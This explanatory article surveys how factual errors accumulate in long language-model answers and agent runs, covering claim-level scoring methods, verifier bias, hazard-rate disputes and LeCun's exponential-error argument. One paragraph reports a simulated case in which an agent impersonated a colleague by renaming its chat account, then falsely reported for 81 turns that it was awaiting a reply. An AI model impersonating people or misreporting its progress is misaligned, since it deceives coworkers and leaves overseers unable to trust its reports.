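# How factual errors accumulate in long AI outputs and agent runs

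## What is counted, and three ways errors can behave

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on a great deal of text that writes by predicting what comes next. People use these models to write reports and answers several pages long, and increasingly as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer over dozens or hundreds of steps. Any sentence or step can be wrong. Researchers study whether the later parts of long outputs are less reliable than the earlier ones, and whether one mistake makes the next more likely. Their findings can seem to conflict, partly because different studies count different things.

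### Claims, steps and trajectories

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, including the question, any documents the user supplied, and its own answer up to that point. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle. This process, called autoregressive generation, makes the model's errors part of its own input. If the third sentence of a biography gives a wrong birthplace, the model computes every later sentence from text that contains that error. The basic procedure never deletes it, although the model may write a correction later.

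Tokens are too small to be true or false, so for written answers researchers count claims, also called atomic facts. A claim is a short statement that carries one checkable piece of information. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims. An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that a chosen set of sources supports, though methods of splitting and checking claims vary.

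For agents, the unit is the step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into a thought, in which the model writes some reasoning; an action, in which it issues a command; and an observation, in which it gets back a result such as a failed test. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, separates the agent, meaning the model and the prompting that together choose the next action, from the harness, the software that executes actions and stores memory. The ordered record of all steps is the trajectory. In the first paper's collection of 2,518 trajectories, runs averaged 28 steps on software repair and 33 on work in a computer terminal, and the longest reached 200.

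Deciding whether a step is wrong takes more judgement than checking a birthplace. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it commits the agent to something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. They don't grade observations, because those come from the environment. A run can contain such an error and still succeed if a later step makes up for it.

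### Number, rate and whole-task success

Take an answer of 100 claims in which each claim has a 1% chance of being false, whatever came before it. On average the answer contains one false claim. Its expected precision is 99%. The chance that it contains no false claim at all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 37%. The same model, writing shorter and longer answers at the same 1% rate, gives these figures:

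| Claims in the answer | Expected false claims | Expected precision | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% | 0.004% |

The table describes one model whose reliability never changes. Errors appear to pile up with length in the second column, the third shows no change, and the last shows a collapse. The table contains no compounding in the strict sense, where an earlier error raises the chance of later ones.

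The 37% also depends on errors being independent, while the other two figures do not. If errors cluster, so that nine answers in ten contain no false claims and the tenth contains ten, the average is still one per answer and precision is still 99%, but 90% of answers are free of error. The share of error-free answers therefore can't be calculated from the error rate alone.

When answers differ in length, a comparison of two models' accuracy can depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, a deliberately difficult sample. Individual claims from GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. The two measures can even rank models differently.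 In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of four models, o3 had a slightly smaller share of wrong claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a larger share of answers with at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%). It also made more correct claims per answer (7.7 against 6.8). The gaps are small, and the answer-level figure leaves out minor errors, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

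Measuring whole-task success also requires deciding which errors are fatal. One wrong figure ruins a table of drug doses, but a biography with a wrong middle name is still useful. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long chains of dependent calls to other software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when given each one alone. If segments failed independently and every failure counted, it would pass about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark grades only the final segment and the earlier results that later ones depend on, so errors elsewhere in the chain don't affect the score.

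### Rising rate, flat rate and recovery

If the error rate is flat, the hundredth claim or step is as likely to be wrong as the first. When any error makes the whole output or run fail, the chance of success falls by the same proportion with each added claim or step. This exponential decline is the basis of a well-known argument about compounding errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that at 99% reliability per step, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at step 69. Chen and colleagues call such calculations a useful null model and say that the evidence has not confirmed it as a law.

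If the rate rises, the line slopes upward, and success stays high early on before dropping steeply. Compounding would produce this slope, but other causes would too. A model may run out of well-known facts on a subject and turn to ones it has learned less reliably, or its accuracy may decline because the text it has to process has grown long.

Recovery means the run returns to a correct state after an error. With recovery, the share of runs in a wrong state rises at first, then levels off once repairs are as frequent as new errors, or falls if repairs become more frequent. The success rate falls slowly as runs get longer. The invented numbers below illustrate the contrast. In the flat and rising rows, any error makes the run fail.

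| Pattern | Chance of a new error | Success at 50 steps | At 100 steps | At 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1% at every step | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| Rising | 1% at step 50, 2% at step 100, 4% at step 200 | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| Recovery | 1% at every step, with three errors in four undone | 88% | 78% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about six in ten survive. The parameters are illustrative, but the example shows how heavily survival over a long run depends on repair, even when new errors arrive at the same rate.

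The measured recovery rate depends on what counts as recovery. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a judge model to read runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tests of multi-turn tool use. It reports that later steps corrected 18.74% of the wrong steps, and that 14.19% of the runs containing errors had all of them corrected. Rahman and colleagues instead count a run as recovered if it solves the task despite its first mistake, and 30.5% of their runs did. The models and tasks also differ, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

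Errors can also clump together. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the step after a correct one was wrong 3.0% of the time, and the step after a wrong one was wrong 40.4% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect hard tasks, which produce many errors regardless of what came before, but taken at face value, it means that one error makes another much more likely at the next step. Even so, the error rate need not keep rising. If only the immediately preceding step mattered, the rate would go from 3.0% at the start to about 4.8% within five or six steps and then stay there, because about 60% of wrong steps are followed by a correct one.

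### What a falling success curve leaves open

Success falls with length in every row of the table above, but at different speeds. A researcher who ran one task at 50, 100 and 200 steps could tell the rising error rate from the flat one. Recovery would still be hard to spot, because undoing three errors in four gives exactly the same success figures as a flat 0.25% error rate with no recovery. The researcher would have to examine the individual steps to tell those two cases apart.

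Most benchmarks offer less than that. Their tasks vary in length, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy, with a constant 0.2% chance of fatal error per step, and half are hard, with a constant 5%. Overall success is 49% at 50 steps, 41% at 100 and 34% at 200. The curve flattens because the hard tasks drop out early, and more than nine in ten of the successes at 50 steps are on easy tasks. A reader who took the curve as the history of a single agent would conclude that half of all runs fail within 50 steps and only about a sixth of the remainder in the next 50, and would wrongly infer that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes the same effect in ageing groups of people, animals and machines, where the individuals at highest risk tend to leave first.

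This point is now the subject of a dispute about AI agents. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that this rate falls during a task, based on curves of success against task length (measured by the time a human would need). Ord's earlier essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), from Forethought, had warned that a mixture of constant hazards declines more slowly than an exponential curve. Zhao (2026) built on this warning in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proving that for a common form of success curve, falling, constant and rising hazards within tasks can all yield exactly the same curve if difficulty varies between tasks in a suitable way. More data of the same kind would therefore not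 show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises.

Different data would separate changes in the hazard within tasks from differences between tasks. One could observe the same task at several lengths, or run each task repeatedly and record how often two runs both succeed. In Zhao's model, a hazard that rises more steeply within tasks can match the observed curve only if tasks differ more from one another, which makes two runs of the same task agree more often. The repeated-run method assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed, but shared infrastructure or near-identical outputs could violate that assumption.

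Plots of error against position in written answers have a similar weakness. Only long answers have a hundredth claim, and their subjects may be harder or easier than those of shorter answers.

### False statements and wrong actions

An AI can make a false claim, take a wrong action, such as deleting the wrong file, or update its record of the task incorrectly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the last kind of error by giving models a list of words with numbers attached and asking them to keep a running total. Say the true total so far is 50, the model has 40, and the next word is worth 7. If the model answers 47, its total is wrong but its update is correct. The paper's step accuracy counts that answer as correct, while its task accuracy counts the whole sequence as failed from the first slip onward. Anyone who scored only the totals would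 find an error at every later position and could mistake one slip for many.

A false statement causes a wrong action when it stays in the agent's context or memory and a later step relies on it without checking. A wrong birthplace that no later sentence uses remains one error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the more damaging case, in which an early mistake enters an intermediate table or a stored hypothesis and later steps build on it, so the final output is internally consistent but wrong. Rahman and colleagues used AI judges to sort mistakes into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones. About 69% of reasoning mistakes were fresh, compared with 35% of mistaken actions, which suggests that many mistaken actions follow from earlier mistakes. The judges agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

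Wrong actions can also occur without any false statement. In their analysis of failed runs, Wang and colleagues distinguish fabricated facts and misread observations from bad decisions made with adequate information. A wrong action can also lead to false statements. In a case they describe from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and from then on acted as if Alex had received it. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

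## Scoring long answers claim by claim

Most of the evidence on whether long answers become less accurate comes from measuring factual precision. The results depend on how researchers split an answer into claims and check them, and some choices can make a model's accuracy seem to fall when it has not changed.

Many sentences are only partly true, so long answers are scored claim by claim, even though scoring whole sentences would be simpler. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that the sentences in ChatGPT's short biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

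### One biography, from text to score

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people check a four-sentence, machine-written biography of Jonathan Haagensen. It describes him as a Brazilian actor, model and musician who was born in Rio de Janeiro in February 1983 and whose upbringing in the Vidigal favela influenced his artistic career. According to the biography, he first won wide recognition as Cabeleira in Fernando Meirelles's acclaimed film *City of God* (2002). It adds that the film, about the rise of organised crime in Rio's suburbs, received four Academy Award nominations and brought its cast international attention.

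Scoring starts with splitting the text into claims, usually with a language model. These four sentences yield about 16 claims. Six come from the first sentence: that Haagensen is Brazilian, an actor, a model and a musician, plus the date and place of birth. Another splitter might treat "Brazilian actor" as one claim and count 15.

Next, each claim has to make sense by itself. "The film received four Academy Award nominations" is useless as a search query until the software replaces "the film" with *City of God*. A mistake in this step can make a true claim false or impossible to check.

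The software then looks for evidence, and a verifier, usually another language model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues' method, BAFE (Bi-Level Atomic Fact Evaluation), checks a Wikipedia page first and searches the web only if that page does not support the claim. For the Academy Award claim, the web search found the film's own Wikipedia entry, which confirmed the four nominations. An older method, SAFE, ran several searches on the same claim. The results repeatedly included a line from a film database that gave "75 wins & 50 nominations" next to the words "Academy Awards". SAFE's verifier counted all 50 as Academy Award nominations and rejected the true claim.

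The last step is to calculate factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports every claim except the one about Vidigal's influence on Haagensen's career, which no source discusses. Then 15 of 16 claims are supported, and factual precision is 94%. SAFE's wrong verdict on the nominations would lower it to 88%. Skipping claims too vague to check, as some methods do, would remove the one about Vidigal and raise the score from 94% to 100%. To score a model, researchers average the factual precision of many answers.

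### From FActScore to BAFE

Min and colleagues established the procedure in 2023. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators then corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each biography and labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The resulting precision, called FActScore, was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version in which a language model judges each claim against passages from Wikipedia.

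FActScore measures whether a chosen source supports each claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues chose to measure support because sources can conflict and users trust different ones. This works fairly well for biographies, but when the source is Wikipedia, a true claim that it omits lowers the score just as a false one does.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a search query for each claim, reads the short snippets that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it gives a verdict. SAFE also rewrites claims to make them self-contained and drops those it considers irrelevant. Wei and colleagues released it with LongFact,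 a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics from chemistry to history. *IUQ* (2026) uses 50 LongFact prompts whose subjects have Wikipedia entries, but checks the answers against Wikipedia instead of using SAFE, to make the work easier to reproduce. Its results are therefore not comparable with SAFE's.

The same 2024 work introduced a score that also rewards answers for containing enough information. Let N be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Precision is P = S/N. The researcher chooses a number K of supported claims that a complete answer should contain, and recall is R = S/K, capped at 1. The combined score is F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or zero if no claim has support. Here is how the Haagensen biography compares with an invented longer answer under two values of K:

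| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@K with K = 15 | F1@K with K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haagensen biography | 15 of 16 | 94% | 97% | 63% |
| Longer answer | 30 of 40 | 75% | 86% | 83% |

The biography gets the higher score if 15 claims are enough, but the lower score if a complete answer needs 32. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets the required number, K, to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models it compares, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the study. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same method with GPT-5 as the verifier, but sets K to the median number of supported claims.

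Song and colleagues mainly criticised how earlier methods split text into claims. FActScore and SAFE extract everything in a text, including opinions and trivia. SAFE had produced the claim "3.2 is a number", and had split a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. An error in that remark could therefore count several times. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims about specific events or states. It also shows the extracting model the neighbouring sentences, so that the model can work out what words like "he" and "the film" refer to as it extracts each claim. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. The method is still slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and requires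 about 60 calls to models and search engines, which takes around 100 seconds.

Song and colleagues also had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted fewer than 3%. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining 42%, often because the results didn't mention part of the claim. VeriScore counts these claims as unsupported, so an "unsupported" claim in studies of this kind is often one that the search neither confirmed nor contradicted, and it may well be true.

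In 2025, Zhao and colleagues designed BAFE to check large numbers of claims efficiently for a study of answer length. BAFE drops SAFE's relevance filter and runs one search per claim instead of five. To test it, they had three annotators with full internet access judge 786 claims from 18 biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. All three annotators agreed on 685 claims, and a majority vote settled the rest.

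| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |

BAFE's advantage over SAFE is plausible, since a whole Wikipedia page gives more context than a handful of snippets. The comparison puts FActScore at a disadvantage, because it checks claims against one Wikipedia page while the annotators could accept evidence from anywhere on the web. For example, the biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but only the film's page confirms it. BAFE's designers also ran the test, on a small sample of 18 biographies.

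No method could reach 100% on such a test, because human annotators disagree with each other. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 cases where annotators disagreed, they attributed only 24% to annotators' mistakes. Most of the others came from differences in interpretation, such as whether Ramesses III "established the stability" of Egypt by defending it from outside threats.

### What precision leaves out

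An answer can have perfect precision and still mislead by omission. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that reports her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she returned to it and became queen. Declining to answer can help a model's score, because FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests and InstructGPT almost none. Precision also doesn't measure how many claims an answer makes. In a later comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4's biographies contained 61 claims on average and ChatGPT's 37.

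F1@K measures how much information an answer gives but not how important it is. Fifteen minor facts about Mary I receive the same recall score as fifteen that include how she gained the throne. Similarly, a false middle name lowers precision as much as a false cause of death. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a recall measure that accounts for the importance of omitted facts, which requires a person or model to rank the facts first.

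The gap that matters most for research on compounding errors concerns claims that depend on one another. Suppose the biography had put Haagensen in the wrong film but described that film accurately. Its year, director, subject, reception and award nominations would be five true claims about a film that has nothing to do with Haagensen. BAFE would accept all five because it doesn't check relevance. FActScore's annotators could label them irrelevant, which would count against the model. The same mistake would thus look fairly contained under BAFE and like a run of consecutive errors under FActScore. Annotators labeled about 14% of InstructGPT's claims irrelevant, mostly because they depended on an earlier unsupported claim.

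### How a verifier can create a false decline

Automatic verifiers make two kinds of mistake: they reject true claims and accept false ones. Call the true precision p, the share of true claims that the verifier rejects r, and the share of false claims that it accepts a. The measured precision is then

p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a.

The first term counts the true claims that pass and the second the false claims that slip through. Now suppose that a model's true precision is 97% from the beginning of its answers to the end, but that the verifier rejects slightly more of the true claims near the end:

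| Part of the answer | True precision | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 97% | 8% | 20% | 89.8% |
| Late | 97% | 12% | 20% | 86.0% |

The score falls by 3.8 points even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues measured a decline of about the same size with BAFE when they asked for 500-word biographies instead of 100-word ones.

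Claims late in a long answer may well be harder to confirm. A biography usually opens with nationality and profession, which any source will mention, and moves on to details that few sources cover. Fan and colleagues point out that search snippets often miss evidence in tables, in footnotes or far down a page, and that this matters most for obscure or technical claims. Such a claim can fail the check even when it is true. Human annotators make the same mistake. Some who worked for Min and colleagues rejected a statement that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul* because it appeared on the newspaper's Wikipedia page and not on Arbore's.

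Verifier errors also vary with the text being checked. One of Min and colleagues' automatic scorers came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT but was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Another was within a point for PerplexityAI but 6.8 points too high for ChatGPT. Some of the close matches arose because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out, and they may not cancel equally at the start and end of an answer.

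The distortion can also hide a real decline. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of false claims throughout. If true precision drops from 97% to 93% while the share of true claims rejected falls from 12% to 8%, measured precision rises from 86.0% to 87.0%. A verifier with constant error rates still understates a decline. If it always rejects 8% of true claims and accepts 20% of false ones, measured differences are 72% as large as the real ones, so a true fall of 4 points shows up as 2.9.

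Researchers can rule this out by having people label a sample of early claims and a sample of late ones, estimating r and a separately for each, and solving the formula for p. A single agreement figure such as BAFE's 89.31% is not enough, because it mixes the two kinds of error and averages over all positions. It also depends on what share of the test claims are true. If 90% are, a verifier that accepts everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Better test material is now available in FastFact-Bench, which *ElementCheck* (2026) uses. It contains 400 long answers, averaging 465 words, from five earlier benchmarks, with human labels for both the splitting and the verdicts.

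### Where current models stand

No single number describes the accuracy of current models, because the tests differ so much in difficulty and method. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a similar problem in research on improving factuality, which has lacked common benchmarks and a reliable metric.

Errors have become rare on well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 models, released in 2025, got about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact without searching the web, so the benchmark can show only small differences between newer models. According to OpenAI figures reported by the news site Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, and 5.8% of its answers had at least one major error.

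Developers publish safety reports, called system cards, with new models. Those from 2026 describe further progress but mostly compare each model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol makes slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports substantially fewer errors for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of conversations, with the largest gains at the lowest reasoning settings. Both cards measure the share of answers with any error, which depends on answer length, and the conversations are again a deliberately difficult sample. Anthropic describes hallucination, or stating unfounded claims as fact, as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

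Models do much worse on harder tests. Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026. It starts with 950 questions on law, medicine, scientific research and programming, and a simulated user asks two more after each. Models must cite sources for their factual claims. For everything except programming, an automatic judge reads the cited documents in full and fails a claim if the reference is wrong or does not contain what the model attributes to it. In a check on about 120 claims, this judge agreed with people on 87.9% of decisions about content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. For programming, the benchmark counts whole answers that use non-existent packages or functions.

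Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average failure rate, 30.2%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking with search failed 38.2% of the time. Without search, Opus 4.5 failed 60.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 Thinking 53.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro 61.9%. A true claim with an inadequate citation also counts as a failure, so these are not rates of false statements. On the research questions, models with search rarely cited the wrong work. Only 7.0% of Opus 4.5's references and 6.4% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's failed in this way. Much more often, the cited work did not support the details of the claim, which happened for 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. One reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found. All of these models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

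*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) presents SciConBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents with research tools can reach the conclusions of systematic reviews of medical evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol did best of seven recent models on 185 Cochrane reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026, with a factual precision of 44% and a recall of 45%. Its combined score was 0.411, up from 0.337 for the best system when the benchmark first appeared.

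## The argument that errors compound exponentially

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known argument for expecting long outputs to fail. He presented it in his opening statement at the New York University debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* The argument rests on a short formula, and the dispute is mostly about whether that formula describes real models.

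### LeCun's argument

The possible answers to a question form a tree. Each branch is a possible next token, and each path from the root to a leaf is a complete answer. The correct answers form a smaller tree inside this one. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and any token may take the answer outside the smaller tree.

LeCun spelled out the consequence on Twitter, in posts that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs inevitably err") reproduces. Let e be the probability that any token leaves the tree of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

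P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

This is the constant-rate decline described earlier, applied to tokens instead of claims or steps. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun granted that training can reduce e but argued that it can't remove the problem. He thought a real solution would require models that stay fluent without generating text autoregressively.

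In slides for a July 2023 talk, LeCun (2023) called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The same slide appears in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), and he was still calling them "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Brando Miranda traces the argument to LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The 2023 tweets and slides state the formula explicitly.

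### What the formula needs

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun also assumes that errors should be counted per token. He himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

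Independence turns out to matter less than the other assumptions. Let e₁ be the chance that the first token leaves the correct tree, e₂ the chance that the second does so if the first did not, and so on. Then the probability that the whole answer stays inside is

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ),

however strongly the tokens depend on one another. If none of these chances ever drops below some floor, say 0.1%, the product is at most 0.999^n and the exponential decline follows. LeCun could therefore give up independence and keep the conclusion, as long as the floor exists.

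The conclusion fails without a floor on the error rate. Suppose the chance of leaving the tree is 1% at the first token, half of that at the second, a third at the third, and so on. An answer of 1,000 tokens is then correct 93% of the time, compared with 0.004% at a constant 1%. So the argument depends on whether a model's chance of going wrong keeps shrinking as the text proceeds. That seems possible for a proof whose method is already chosen, but less likely for a biography that introduces a new date in every paragraph, since each date is another chance to be wrong.

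The formula also gives only the chance that an output has no errors, so it doesn't measure compounding, and its result is the same whether or not the first error leads to more. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a simple model of compounding, in which the chance of error at each step equals a baseline plus a fixed fraction, c, of the sum of the error probabilities at all earlier steps. The chance of error then grows by a factor of 1 + c at every step. If the baseline and c are both 1%, it reaches 2.7% at step 100 and 7.2% at step 200. The expected number of errors in 200 steps is 6.3, compared with 2 without compounding, but the chance of a run with no errors is still 0.99^200, or 13%. The paper presents the recurrence as a qualitative approximation and does not fit it to data.

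### Many correct continuations

LeCun's version of the argument already allows for a correct answer to be worded in many ways. A biography can open with "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" or "Born in Warsaw, Marie Curie", and the tree of correct answers contains both. Versions that compare outputs word by word with a single reference text fail, because they count either opening as an error when the reference has the other.

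*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes the argument while allowing for small errors. It measures the distance in meaning between the model's text and a correct answer, counts a paraphrase as distance zero, and accepts any output within a chosen tolerance. If an output that is still acceptable has at least a probability ε of going out of tolerance at every step, the chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most exp(−εL), which is about 37% for ε = 1% and L = 100. Small errors increase the risk because each one leaves less tolerance for the next.

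The exponential result therefore holds even under a generous definition of correctness. But Majumdar's proof assumes that adding tokens never brings a wrong text closer to a right one, so later text can't undo an earlier error. The proof doesn't establish whether models do recover from errors in practice.

Majumdar also argues that the damage from an error depends on how strongly later tokens are tied to earlier ones. Measured over 32 tokens, outputs from coding and mathematics benchmarks showed mostly local dependence, while news summaries and stories showed weaker links spread across the whole text. Majumdar concludes that code confines errors better than poetry does. But the measurements concern statistical links between words, not the spread of actual mistakes, and a misnamed variable at the top of a program can break a line far below it.

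### A few decisive tokens

Counting tokens creates a different problem, because padding an answer lowers its predicted chance of being error-free. An answer with 100 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, is free of error 37% of the time. If the answer is 2,000 tokens long, that corresponds to an e of 0.05% per token. If harmless phrases pad the same claims out to 4,000 tokens, the formula with the same e puts the chance at 14%, although the answer contains no new claim that could be false. Most tokens in the padded version have almost no chance of making it untrue.

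Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a theory on this observation. They divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, which carry facts, logical steps and changes of topic, and the remaining n − k, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With separate error rates for the two kinds, the formula becomes

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k).

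They expect the error rate of ordinary tokens to approach zero as context builds up, so that reliability depends on k. They also hypothesise that k grows more slowly than the text. If k grows with the logarithm of length, reliability declines as a power law, much more slowly than exponentially. If k grows with the square root of length, the rate of decline is between the two. If k stops growing, the risk stops growing too.

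The table applies their formula with a 1% error rate for key tokens and a 0% rate for the others. The logarithmic row assumes five more key tokens for each tenfold increase in length.

| How many tokens are decisive | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| A fixed 9% | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| The square root of the length | 90% | 72% | 37% |
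| Logarithmic growth, from 10 to 20 | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 9%, but never more than 20 | 91% | 82% | 82% |

If a fixed share of tokens is decisive, the chance of an error-free output still falls exponentially with length, though more slowly when the share is small. The hopeful rows require the number of decisive tokens to grow more slowly than the output, and Arbuzov and colleagues have no direct evidence that it does. Their paper synthesizes earlier work and reports no new experiments. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they based their curves on supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data.

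Arbuzov and colleagues take their main number, 9%, from Fang and colleagues' 2024 study of which tokens in natural text depend on distant context. They elsewhere describe this share of tokens as stable, which would put real texts in the second row of the table. The share also measures dependence on distant context rather than error. A token can be easy to predict from nearby words and still be false, and a birthplace may depend on what the model learned in training but not on anything earlier in the answer. They also cite a finding that 96% of one model's attention went to about 1% of the context, but this measures which parts of its input a model uses, not which parts of its output are wrong.

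The ordinary tokens also have to be extremely reliable. In the last row of the table, an error rate of 0.01% on the 9,980 ordinary tokens would cut success at 10,000 tokens from 82% to about 30%.

The idea of decisive tokens still explains why counting all tokens exaggerates the risk. How k grows probably depends on the kind of text. An argument developed from a few premises may involve a limited number of decisive tokens. In a factual report, each new claim adds at least one, so k grows roughly in proportion to the number of claims, and claims are a better unit to count than tokens.

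### Correction later in the text

Models can also notice and correct their mistakes. Fridman raised a version of this point with LeCun, asking whether the truth might exert a "gravitational pull" on a model, since true statements are presumably common in its training data. LeCun answered that developers can train a model to handle perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that training covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. He said a model can produce nonsense when given prompts outside that fraction, such as those with a random string of characters added or a few words translated into another language.

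This is a reasonable point about unusual questions, but it would apply to a one-line answer as much as a long one. It is relevant to length only if a model's own mistakes make its context unusual.

The writer known as Gwern put the objection more bluntly in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Gwern pointed to "inner monologue", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A model may write down a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer. In that case the probability of error rises and then falls, so it doesn't always increase with length.

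Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave a Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued by writing that this was not true and that Zuckerberg ran Facebook, though on other attempts it carried on with the false premise. A handful of trials is too few to estimate a recovery rate, but it shows that a model can correct a false statement already in the text. The agent studies described earlier do give recovery rates, which are well above zero.

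A defender of LeCun could answer that these corrected texts never left the tree of correct answers, because an answer that makes a mistake, says "wait, that's wrong" and ends well still counts as correct. On that definition, no text can return from outside the tree, and e becomes the chance of a mistake from which no correct answer can follow. This keeps the formula valid but weakens the argument. Almost any false sentence can be followed by a correction, so very few tokens before the end of the answer would make a correct answer impossible, and there is no reason to expect their rate to be constant.

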